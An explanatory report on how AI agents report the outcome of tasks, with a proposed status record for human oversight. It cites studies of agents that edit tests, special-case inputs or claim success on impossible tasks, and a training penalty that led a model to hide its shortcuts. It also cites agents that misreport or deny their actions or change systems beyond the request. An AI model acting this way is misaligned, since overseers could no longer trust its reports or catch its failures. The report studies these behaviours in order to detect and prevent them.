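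GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted another. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case. One made an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

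Giving agents another way to finish greatly reduced false passes for some models. The researchers told agents to submit `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run, if they found an error in the task. On the tasks with contradictory tests, the rate of false passes fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, possible tasks fell only slightly, so the agents don't seem to have used the flag to avoid hard tasks.

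This is the best evidence so far that adding a status can prevent false successes, although it comes from 2025 models. Prompt wording also mattered. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible versions with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one.

Newer models still take such shortcuts. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cheated on 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. In a separate test with impossible tasks on a graphical interface, the warning reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Developers who add a warning therefore have reason to test it on the model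 they use. These tests didn't use the ImpossibleBench tasks, so the figures don't show whether models have improved since GPT-5.

An agent that passes a test through a shortcut hasn't necessarily made a false report, because it could cheat and then admit it. Agents that do misrepresent their work don't always plan to. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, notes that a model's reasoning before a misleading report is often no more than "Let me summarize what I've done." It also finds that models that cheat more on agent tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to produce something plausible.

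An agent may also assume that its last action worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that had to send private messages to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. Its click to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's failed, and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike. Such an agent would probably report that it had messaged both colleagues, and only a check of the chat would show otherwise.

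Some cases are harder to explain as a slip. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done.

### What agents may learn from a penalty

A company that wants fewer unfinished tasks might penalize its agents during training each time they report GaveUp. An agent could avoid the penalty by finishing more tasks, but also by reporting a different status when it gives up.

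Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

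Features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common in the model's solutions, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If that means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while the reasoning appeared to improve.

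In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although both experiments were small and neither was part of a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

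A penalty for unwelcome statuses could have a similar effect. If an agent loses points for reporting GaveUp but not for reporting an unchecked "success", training will favor agents that report success when they have given up. The overseer would then see fewer failures and have less reason to look for them.

But unlike reasoning, a final status is something a harness can often check against what happened. It can look for the refund in the payment system and penalize only a false claim of success, not a truthful GaveUp. Solver competitions already do this by deducting points for wrong answers but not for "unknown". The Gemini penalty did not depend on whether a statement was true, so a model could reduce the penalty by leaving out an accurate one. Statuses that are hard to check, such as the reason an agent gives for stopping, are more like the Gemini case.

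### Rewarding the report separately from the result

Suppose that finishing a task earns an agent 1 point and a truthful report of failure earns r points. A false report of success also earns 1 point, unless a check catches it, in which case it costs c points. If the check catches false reports with probability d, the expected reward for making one is:

(1 − d) − d × c

In ImpossibleBench, language models acting as monitors caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating on tasks from real software projects. At the lower rate, d = 0.42, a false report of success earns 0.58 points on average if there is no penalty for being caught. A developer could make honestly giving up earn more than that by setting its reward, r, above 0.58. But finishing the task would then earn less than 0.42 points more than giving up, so the agent would have less reason to keep working on a hard task. If the developer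 instead sets r at zero and the penalty for a caught false report, c, above about 1.4, a false report has a negative expected reward, and finishing still earns a full point more than giving up.

A high penalty still favors false reports that the check can't detect, so the developer also has to keep improving the check.

Chen and colleagues tested rewarding correct stops, both alone and together with a reward for finished work. They used an automatic search that changed the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules, and kept the versions that scored best. They didn't train the model.

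One search rewarded only correct handling of impossible tasks, and raised the rate of correct handling from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks it used. In a separate search on the shop tasks, the winning version and the original each handled 8 of 32 new impossible tasks correctly. The winning version also completed only 9 of 32 possible tasks, compared with 19 for the original. It didn't wrongly refuse any of the possible tasks, so a count of false stops would have missed this drop.

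Other searches gave equal credit for handling an impossible task correctly and for completing a possible one. On the command-line tasks used in the search, the share of impossible tasks handled correctly rose from 53.1% to 76.6%, and the share of possible tasks completed rose from 55.8% to 72.1%. On the new shop tasks, the winning version handled 10 of the 32 impossible tasks correctly and completed 19 of the 32 possible ones.

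Rewarding both kinds of result seems to have avoided the loss of useful work, but two extra successes, with only one attempt per task, are little evidence of better judgment on unfamiliar problems. Because the model never changed, the experiment also can't show whether training a model on truthful reports would make it report truthfully on new tasks.

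## Whether statuses help people interpret failures

Even a correct status can leave a user unsure what it means. In an archived email exchange with Weber and Fernandez, John Hughes described trying to prove something at the level of high-school algebra in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle called the SMT solver CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, which returned "unknown" after about 22 seconds. Hughes asked whether this was a bug and, if not, what it might mean.

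Tjark Weber answered that CVC4 had stopped without finding a proof or a counterexample. Weber thought it was rarely worth finding out why, and advised Hughes to try another solver or an interactive proof. Matthew Fernandez added that CVC4 might have stopped because it lacked a feature needed for part of the problem, or because it ran out of time or memory.

Fernandez also explained a confusing error that CVC4 had printed below "unknown". It concerned an unsat core, a set of constraints that contradict each other. Isabelle had probably requested one without first checking that the answer was "unsat". The solver was working as intended, but Hughes saw the error directly under a status he didn't recognize.

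SMT-LIB's reason field could have narrowed down the explanation, but Hughes would still have needed Weber's advice, because a newcomer can't infer from the word "incomplete" that they should try another solver. A single exchange can't show how common this confusion is, but it is a clear example of a status that helps only readers who know how to respond to it.

### Endings and causes

A status recorded when a run stops describes how it ended, but someone diagnosing the run later needs the cause, which may lie much earlier. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. At step 51, a safety filter blocked something else. The diagnostic program identified the filter as the cause, but changing the filter would not have supplied the missing PDF.

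*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, notes that faulty runs often finish without an error signal.

Readers can also mistake how a run ended for why it failed. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) classified 18 of 32 failed coding-agent runs as "Exceeded iteration limit without progress". Joshi had deliberately set the limit as low as one or two iterations in some runs, and found that such limits stopped agents whose initial approach was sound. The category covers both these agents, which needed a higher limit, and agents going in circles, which a higher limit would not have helped.

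Barke and colleagues assigned each of 170 failed runs one of nine causes. An agent or its harness could in principle report four of these at the time: the request lacked necessary information, no tool existed for the requested action, a safety rule or access restriction blocked the agent, or a system was unreachable. According to the published percentages, these four account for 45 of the runs. Most of the other 125 involved mistakes, such as misreading a tool's output, that the agent would presumably have corrected if it had noticed them. For about three-quarters of the failures, a status could therefore record how the run ended but probably not why it went wrong.

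### Who labels the failures

The best-known list of causes is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) write in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* that MAST came from analyzing over 1,600 traces (records of runs) from seven agent frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design faults, such as repeating steps; communication faults, such as failing to ask for clarification; and faults in checking the work, such as stopping too early.

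Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Two other studies had people label failures. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and applied them to failed web tasks. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted users' Reddit complaints into 23 categories.

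| Study | Who assigned the labels | Agreement between people | Did anyone decide better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Three people on 15 traces, and a language model for larger numbers | κ = 0.88 | No comparison of developers with and without the labels |
| Luan and colleagues | Three people on 536 failed runs, with a fourth making the final decision | κ = 0.62 for the main category | A repair program did, but the study didn't isolate the label |
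| Barke and colleagues | Three people, who all labeled the same 30 of the 170 runs | κ = 0.89 on average | Not tested |
| Mittal and colleagues | Two people on 95 posts, and a language model on 163,487 | κ = 0.71 on average | Not tested |

The highest agreement values come from the smallest samples. Luan and colleagues' annotators had practiced on examples and chose among only four categories, but they agreed less than MAST's annotators, who chose among 14. They agreed more on where a run went wrong. In 74% of runs, all three picked exactly the same step when identifying the earliest one worth correcting. Pointing users to a step may therefore help them more reliably than naming a cause.

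Labeling is also slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in total, so the researchers built AgentRx to automate the work. The program writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any policy document and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx counts them in the tool's response. A language model then reads the list of failed checks, picks the first error the agent never recovered from, and assigns it a cause.

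On average, AgentRx found the right step 75% more often than an earlier method. On retail customer-service tasks, it found the exact step in 43% of failed runs, compared with 19% for the earlier method. It identified the right cause in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on where the runs came from.

In a third of the failed runs on AgentRx's retail tasks, annotators judged that the agent lacked information it needed from the user. AgentRx identified none of these cases in a breakdown of one configuration. Perhaps the simplest remedy is for the agent to ask the customer. If it had paused in a state such as A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED, the status would have shown at the time that it needed user input, with no diagnosis afterwards.

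### What users remember

Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 reports of failures in the Reddit posts. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 10.3% were about agents that misreported their actions, and 4.5% were about agents that stopped too early. These figures describe what people post about, and the language model that sorted the posts found only about two-thirds of the failures that the human annotators identified.

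The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read descriptions of five categories, each with a short scenario. Between them, they reported having experienced all 23. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology from memory, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

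This is modest evidence that a list helps people recognize failures. Some participants may have said yes to a scenario that was only vaguely familiar, and the survey didn't test whether recognizing a failure led to a better response. Participants also expected the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. If an agent doesn't notice or report such a failure, its status won't reveal it either.

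### Tests with human readers

Joshi's study comes closest to testing readers directly. Twenty people, half of them software developers, each looked at three failed runs, one shown as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one as a structured report. They had to say what had gone wrong and propose a fix, which two experts then rated.

| | Raw trace | Trace and model's explanation | Structured report |
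|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: correct cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: correct cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The differences are large, but they don't show that labels alone help, because the structured report combined a category with a diagram of the run, an explanation and recommended fixes. Eighteen participants volunteered that the diagrams were very helpful, and the experts noted that the recommendations had directly improved the proposed fixes. A participant could have scored well by copying a recommendation without understanding the category.

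The study's details are also open to doubt because it had one author and only 20 judgments per format, and its figures for planning failures conflict. The breakdown of the 32 failures lists one planning failure, but the discussion puts them at 43.8%.

Other studies of how people debug agents stop before participants have to decide what to do next. In the user study for *DiLLS* (2026), a tool that summarizes agents' behavior in layers, participants located failures and suggested improvements but had no time to try them. In the study for *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for coding agents, twelve students and doctoral candidates answered questions about what an agent had done and looked for bugs. Someone can answer such questions correctly and still not know whether to allow more time, try another tool or give up.

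### Tests with programs as readers

Luan and colleagues tested whether information about a failure helps a program repair it. They took 536 failed runs by systems of several agents and compared ways of trying again:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no information about the failure | 3 | 6.9% |
| Show the system its failed answer and ask it to look for mistakes | 3 | 4.3% |
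| Have a second agent criticize the failed answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Return to a random step and continue | 1 | 3.7% |
| Return to a suspicious step, with advice based on the type of failure | 1 | 20.1% |

Written criticism of the final answer did no better than starting again blindly. The last method repaired about three times as many failures as a fresh start, with a third of the attempts. It supplied a location, a category and evidence from the trace, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the step and how much from the advice. Testing a version that returned to the suspicious step without naming the category would help to separate the two effects.

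The study also shows how easily a chance success can be mistaken for a repair. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. One task was to find how often New Year's Eve had been snowy in Chicago over ten years, but the agents couldn't get the weather records. With two of the methods, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate. With the blind restart, they answered 30%, based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted this as correct. An overseer who judged the three methods by that result would have favored the blind restart, even though its answer was a guess.

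Feedback about a failure seems to help most when there is something specific to fix. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions or code after failing. The agents did better on new tasks mainly when their failures had an identifiable, repairable cause, such as a faulty rounding rule that the researchers had planted. The paper notes that this explanation is unproven because its experiments differed in several ways at once. But it fits Weber's advice to Hughes, who could not change CVC4's internal limits and only needed to know what to try next.

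*Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) argues that a final outcome label is not enough to guide recovery from a failure. Two engineers examined 257 unresolved runs and found that most had failed because of problems in the process, such as how the agent responded when a tool failed. The paper recommends keeping detailed records such as return codes and passing on only advice that the evidence supports.

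### What incident investigators would record

Aviation has long used codes for the causes of accidents. Its Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts them into four levels, from an individual's unsafe act up to the influence of the organization. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes something similar for incidents in which agents cause harm. It distinguishes system factors, such as training data, from contextual factors, such as an unavailable tool, and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

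Their system deliberately allows several causes for one incident. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the developer could improve how the agent screens its inputs, and the company using the agent could block such pages. A single label would point to only one of these remedies.

Ezell and colleagues also match each type of cause to the records that investigators would need to confirm it: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The precedent from aviation supports this design, but they don't test whether investigators reach better decisions with their categories.

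### Could a status make readers worse off?

A neat label may give readers false confidence. Joshi's participants were more confident with the structured report than with the raw trace. Developers, for example, averaged 6.1 out of 7 with the report and 3.2 with the trace. Participants were also right more often with the report, so the extra confidence may have been justified. But Joshi's automatic classifier had mislabeled 6 of the 32 failures, and the averages don't show how confident people were when the report was wrong.

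Whether a label helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let b be the chance that a reader chooses the right action from the log alone. With a label, let h be that chance when the label is right and w when it is wrong. If a share q of labels is right, the labels help when:

q × h + (1 − q) × w > b

Suppose readers correctly interpret 60% of failures without a label, 90% with a correct label and 20% with a wrong one. Labels then help only if more than 57% of them are correct, a threshold that falls within AgentRx's accuracy range of 46% to 66%. The percentages for readers are invented, since nobody has measured them, but they show why it matters whether a label diagnoses a failure or records how the run ended. A harness that enforces a time limit will almost always be right that the limit ended the run.

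An accurate failure label can still mislead readers about how serious the failure is. Sebin and colleagues used MAST to label 310 runs in which agents investigated computer outages. "Step repetition", a MAST failure mode, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs by one model, Kimi-K2. An engineer checking whether a service has recovered has good reason to repeat the same query. The group's article, which some of MAST's developers co-wrote, first gives "incorrect verification" as the leading example of a fatal flaw and later lists it among the recoverable ones. If specialists classify the same failure inconsistently, an ordinary overseer needs more than its name to judge how serious it is.

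Another objection is that a short list hides new kinds of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with separate owners and private information, and found failure modes that MAST lacks, such as when an agent has an ability that goes undiscovered. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 traces from the MAST collection, 7.6% received a label that MAST doesn't have.

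A small sample of runs seems to be enough to find the broad categories of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyzed 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 contained all 17 of its broader categories but only about 81% of its 26 most specific labels. Finding nearly all of the specific labels took 2,000 runs. The samples could reveal only labels already in the full list, so they can't show whether the whole study missed other kinds of failure.

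Developers can partly answer this objection by estimating the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 200 test runs, the estimate is 6/200, or about 3%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every run and stops testing when the bound is low enough.

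The method works only if a person or program can recognize a new kind of failure. If annotators force every failure into a short list of categories, the estimate will soon fall to zero however many new kinds appear. Li and colleagues suggest a more practical test, in which a failure can count as new if the developer's existing fixes would not deal with it.

The last worry is that people will read the status and stop opening the logs. To some extent they have to, because reading 200 failed runs at 22 minutes each would take 73 hours. But an overseer can open a random sample as well as the runs that look suspicious. If 5% of statuses are wrong, a random sample of 60 logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong status. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants also checks for themselves. After an agent changed more than it should have, they now always review the changes "rather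 than trusting the agent's summary".

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies showed readers the same runs with and without a status and scored their decisions about what to do next. Such an experiment would need fairly few resources. Researchers would collect failed runs whose best next step is known, such as runs of tasks made impossible by removing a tool and runs that reached a limit but usually succeed with a higher one. They would have to repeat each run several times to be sure of the best next step, because reruns vary so much.

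Each reader would see a given run in only one of three forms:

1. The agent's closing message in its own words
2. A status from a fixed list
3. The same status with evidence, such as the payment system's entry for a refund or the pages the agent searched

The reader would then choose whether to accept the result, allow more time, try another method, ask someone for information or permission, or report that the task can't be done. The full log would always be available, and the software would record whether the reader opened it. If readers made worse choices with the status alone, a fourth form with both the message and the status would show whether the missing explanation from the agent was the cause.

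Perhaps one in five statuses should be wrong, so that the researchers can measure h and w in the inequality above. Some runs should fail in ways that no listed status covers. Half the readers should receive a one-page guide to what each status implies, since Hughes had difficulty with the meaning of a correct status.

More serious mistakes should lose more points, so needlessly repeating a refund should lose more than needlessly repeating a search. The researchers should also report the score a reader would get by always choosing the same action, such as "allow more time".

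The experiment would need about 350 independent decisions for each form, compared with 20 in Joshi's study, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct actions. With three forms, 35 readers could make that many decisions by judging 30 runs each, but decisions by the same person aren't fully independent, so recruiting more readers would be safer. The researchers could also give the same runs to the language models that companies use to monitor agents, and report those results separately.

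## Building and reading a status record for agents

Nobody has run that experiment, so a developer who needs agent statuses now has to design them without knowing how readers will respond. The record proposed here combines practices from theorem provers, solver competitions and agent platforms, and nobody has tested the combination.

No single author can supply the whole record. A harness can tell that a run reached its step limit, but not whether the task was possible. An agent can explain why it gave up, but its word doesn't show that a refund exists. Each entry therefore has its own author:

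| Entry | Author | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | Harness | agent ended the run; limit reached; waiting for a person; stopped from outside; safety rule; software error |
| Claim | Agent | complete; impossible; gave up; declined; unknown |
| Evidence | Agent | a pointer to something a checker can inspect; none |
| Check result | Independent checker | confirmed; refuted; inconclusive; not checked |
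| Side effects | Harness, from its log of tool calls | none; a list of changes; uncertain |

As on the SZS status line, the author can add free text after any value. Here is a record for a refund that stopped at a bad moment:

```
stop reason:   limit reached (50 steps)
claim:         (empty)
evidence:      (empty)
check result:  not checked
side effects:  uncertain: $40 refund requested at step 50, no reply seen
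```

The last line tells an employee to look in the payment system before running the refund again.

The claim is empty because the agent never got to make one. The harness shouldn't enter "unknown", because only the agent can make that judgment. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) makes a similar distinction. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that one of the protocol's nine task states, UNSPECIFIED, exists only because the message format needs a value for zero.

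### What ended the run

The harness should take the stop reason from its own log, never from the agent's text. A "limit reached" status has to include which limit was reached and its size, since an overseer can't raise a limit without knowing which one it was. If a second model takes over after a refusal, the harness should keep both stop reasons.

A lost connection can look like the end of a run, but the remote agent may still be working. By default, an A2A call that sends a task to another agent doesn't return until that agent finishes or needs something. Ghumare considers this reasonable when the answer takes a few seconds but not when the work takes much longer, and names it as the most likely cause when calls to an agent time out. The harness should look up the task by its ID before writing a stop reason.

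### What the agent may claim

Each claim needs a short explanation, and each has a situation in which agents are likely to misuse it:

| Claim | What the agent must add | When not to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The result that satisfies each part of the request | A tool failed and the agent substituted something else |
| Impossible | The condition that blocks the task and the limits assumed | A search found nothing |
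| Gave up | What it tried and what it left untried | A limit ended the run |
| Declined | The rule it applied | Someone could grant the missing permission |
| Unknown | What it could not observe | It could have looked but didn't |

Ezell and colleagues give an example of the first misuse. A customer support agent usually looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but when limits on how often it can query the database prevent this, it gives generic advice instead. The reply looks finished, but the customer hasn't received the personalized advice the service is meant to provide, so the agent should not report the status "complete".

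An "impossible" status needs the most detail, because few tasks are impossible under all conditions. A good example is "impossible: the order is 90 days old and the written policy stops at 30; assumes no manager makes an exception". The overseer can check the date and see that a manager might allow an exception. If the agent has only failed to find the order, it should write "gave up: searched current orders by name and email; did not search the archive", so the next person knows where to start.

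"Unknown" has to stay on the list of status values. If the browser crashes just after an agent presses "Pay", the agent may have no evidence of whether the payment went through, and without "unknown" it would have to guess. Developers should still count how often agents use it, because a rising number could mean that the list lacks a value agents need, or that agents have stopped checking what happened.

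OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a rule that could keep the list of status codes short while still allowing additions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires developers to use a listed value for an operation or an error if one applies, and otherwise lets them invent one. A program that reads status records should send any value it doesn't recognize to a person.

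### Evidence and the check

Evidence has to point to something outside the agent's own message, such as the ID of a refund entry, a test log, or a list of the pages the agent searched. "I verified that the refund went through" is only another claim, which SZS calls an Assurance, so the agent should enter "none" as its evidence.

The checker can be a program, another model or a person, as long as it can inspect the outcome without relying on the agent's account. For a payment, it should query the payment system directly, not read a copy of the entry that the agent pasted into its report. The agent must not be able to edit the result of the check.

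When an agent reports "impossible", the checker tests the condition the agent named. It opens the order, reads the date and compares it with the policy. It can refute the claim by showing that the condition doesn't hold or by finding another permitted way to do the task.

A claim can be true even if the evidence given for it is wrong. If the agent gives the wrong ID for a refund entry, the checker should search for the refund by order number before deciding. It should report "refuted" only if it can show that there was no refund, and "inconclusive" if it can't tell. "Not checked" is for claims that no one has examined. TPTP similarly has separate values for a solution that nobody has verified and one that has failed verification.

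The checker also has to name the check it used, because a "pass" from a model that read the transcript is weaker evidence than one from a query to the payment system. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for an evaluation's name, its label (such as "pass") and an explanation, and warns that the possible labels depend on the evaluator.

### What the run left behind

The harness should list every tool call that could have changed something outside the run, and mark each change as made, reversed or uncertain. It can write "none" only if its log shows that the agent did nothing but read.

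The list has to include changes that nobody asked for. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes to the system, and left the computer unusable. A record that covered only the requested task would omit this damage.

Some side effects call for more than a retry or a correction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An unauthorized financial transaction is one example. The guidance advises organizations to retain evidence, and to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. An overseer who finds such an action should follow this advice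 even if the checker has confirmed that the task is complete.

NIST, NSA and CISA also define near-misses as events that cause no incident but carry a foreseeable risk of one. If an agent tries to pay the wrong customer and the bank declines the payment, no money moves, but the attempt still belongs in the record.

### Two hundred runs and three percentages

Suppose a shop's agents handle 200 requests, and a checker examines every claim of "complete" or "impossible". The numbers are invented.

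| Claim or ending | Runs | Check result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 140 | 126 confirmed, 14 refuted |
| Impossible | 22 | 15 confirmed, 4 refuted, 3 inconclusive |
| Gave up | 18 | Not checked |
| Limit reached, no claim | 20 | Not checked |

The shop could report any of three success rates:

- 140 / 200 = 70% completed, according to the agents
- 126 / 200 = 63% confirmed as complete
- 126 / (200 − 15) = 68% confirmed as complete, leaving out the tasks confirmed as impossible

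The 63% figure suits a manager who needs to know how much work is left, because the other 74 customers still need a refund or an explanation. The 68% figure is a better measure of the agents, since it excludes the 15 tasks that nobody could have completed. The 70% figure measures only what the agents claimed.

One in ten of the agents' completion claims was false. The 70% and 68% figures are close only because leaving out the impossible tasks happens to offset most of the false claims.

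The 68% figure also depends on who decides which tasks are impossible. If the shop left out all 22 tasks that the agents called impossible, the rate would be 126 / 178, or 71%, and agents could raise it further by calling hard tasks impossible. Leaving out the three inconclusive cases along with the 15 confirmed ones gives 69%.

Agents often fail to recognize impossible tasks, so there may also be some among the 52 other runs that ended without a confirmed completion or a claim of "impossible" (14 false completions, 18 that gave up and 20 that reached a limit). If five of those tasks were impossible, the rate would be 126 / 180, or 70%. The shop should therefore publish the counts along with any percentage.

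### What the overseer does next

The overseer should read the side effects before acting on anything else in the record, because the right action may be different if the agent has already transferred money.

| Group | Runs | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, confirmed | 126 | Accept, unless the side effects include something nobody asked for |
| Complete, refuted | 14 | Correct anything the customer was told, then finish the task |
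| Limit reached | 20 | Settle uncertain side effects, then allow more only where the log shows progress |
| Gave up | 18 | Try something on the agent's "untried" list, or pass the task to a person |
| Impossible, confirmed | 15 | Explain the condition to the customer, or ask someone who can change it |
| Impossible, refuted | 4 | Return the task with the reason the claim was wrong |
| Impossible, inconclusive | 3 | Have a person decide, and keep these out of both totals until then |

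The 14 false completions are the most urgent, because some of those customers may be waiting for money that nobody has sent. The overseer should also look for a shared cause. If ten of the 14 came from the same failing payment tool, repairing it would do more good than retrying the refunds one at a time.

For the 20 runs that reached a limit, the overseer can rerun five with a higher limit before paying to rerun the rest. If all five reach the new limit without making further progress, the agents are probably repeating the same steps.

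The four refuted claims may have spread to other tasks and notes. In Sun and colleagues' robot experiments, a coordinating agent used one false claim about a blocked drawer to close a second task. The overseer should search for other tasks that relied on any of the four claims and delete those claims from any notes that agents will read later.

The shop can use the 15 confirmed cases to decide what to change. If the 30-day limit is the recorded reason for most of them, the request form could check the order date before an agent starts work.

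### When nobody has written down what counts as done

A check can confirm only what someone has specified. The consultancy Thoughtworks worked on a healthcare system in which insurance analysts asked an agent for data in ordinary language. When a reviewer asked about readmission rates, the agent wrote a valid database query and returned plausible figures, but it had misinterpreted the request. A checker that tested only whether the query ran would have accepted the result.

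One remedy is to write down a few conditions before the work starts. For a refund, the conditions might be that the payment system has an entry for the right order and that the amount covers the item but not the delivery charge. For readmissions, they would include how soon after discharge a patient must return to be counted. The check result covers only those conditions, so the checker should list them.

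The agent can draft the conditions, but the user or developer should approve them, because the agent may otherwise choose ones that are easy to meet. If nobody is available to approve them, the agent can still state how it understood the request, for example "complete, taking the refund to exclude delivery". A customer who meant something else can then spot the mistake quickly.

For some tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, no list of conditions is enough to establish success. A person who has read the letter can confirm that it is tactful. If nobody has read it, the result is "not checked", even if a program has confirmed that the letter exists and has the right length.

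### When checking costs more than the task

Let p be the share of claims that are false, L the loss from accepting a false one, and k the cost of a check. If the check always catches false claims, it is worth doing when:

p × L > k

In the example, p for completion claims is 14 / 140, or 10%. If each false claim the shop accepts costs it $40 in follow-up work, checking a claim saves $4 on average. That saving easily justifies an automatic query to the payment system, but probably not having an employee spend 20 minutes reading the log.

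For low-value tasks, the shop can check a random sample. Suppose it checks 40 of the 140 completion claims and confirms 36. The best estimate is that 126 of the 140 are true, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 134. The other 100 claims stay "not checked", because marking them "confirmed" based on the sample would hide the false ones among them.

Individual losses can differ greatly from the average, so the shop should always check claims about large payments, deleted data and messages to outsiders. It should also keep sampling even if p seems low, since p may change whenever the shop changes the model, the tools or the kind of request.

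### Half-finished work

It is better to give each part of a task its own claim and check result than to add a "partial" status for the whole run. "Partial" would cover both an agent that paid one invoice out of 50 and an agent that paid 49, and it wouldn't show which ones remain. With separate results, the record might show 47 invoices complete and confirmed, two where the agent gave up, and one that is impossible to pay because the supplier has closed its account. The run as a whole is not complete, but the next agent has only three invoices to deal with.

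This works less well when the parts depend on each other. If an agent books a flight to a conference but can't get a ticket, having the flight may be worse than having neither. Whoever sets the task should specify which parts have to succeed together. If one of them fails, the overseer treats the others as side effects to reverse.

Success rates should count whole tasks, with parts reported separately. Otherwise one job with 50 easy invoices would outweigh 49 failed refunds.

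### Statuses passed up through several agents

An agent that delegates work to another may see very little of what happened. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees only a public description of the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. If the remote agent reports COMPLETED, the client has only an unverified claim that the task is done.

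The coordinator should therefore pass on each original record unchanged and add its own. It may change "not checked" to "confirmed" only after checking the result. Small error rates compound across delegated parts. If 10% of completion claims are false, as in the example, and a job depends on five parts with independent errors, all five claims will be true only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

When the coordinator has to go ahead before anyone can check, it can record "assumed complete: not checked", modeled on the SZS value Assumed.

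A coordinator also shouldn't apply the status of one part to the whole job. One agent's exhausted budget may be a small share of the total, and a task reported as "impossible" with one supplier may still work with another.

Ghumare advises developers to assume that some automatic A2A notifications will arrive twice, so a coordinator should count tasks by ID. A2A also rejects new messages to a task that has reached a final state, so if a checker later refutes a COMPLETED task, the coordinator has to open a new task and link it to the old record.

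### Who could maintain the list

Someone needs to revise the list of statuses over time. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of agent failure modes after a year of tests on deployed systems. Statuses will change too, but they should change more slowly than failure modes, because there are fewer ways for a run to end than to go wrong.

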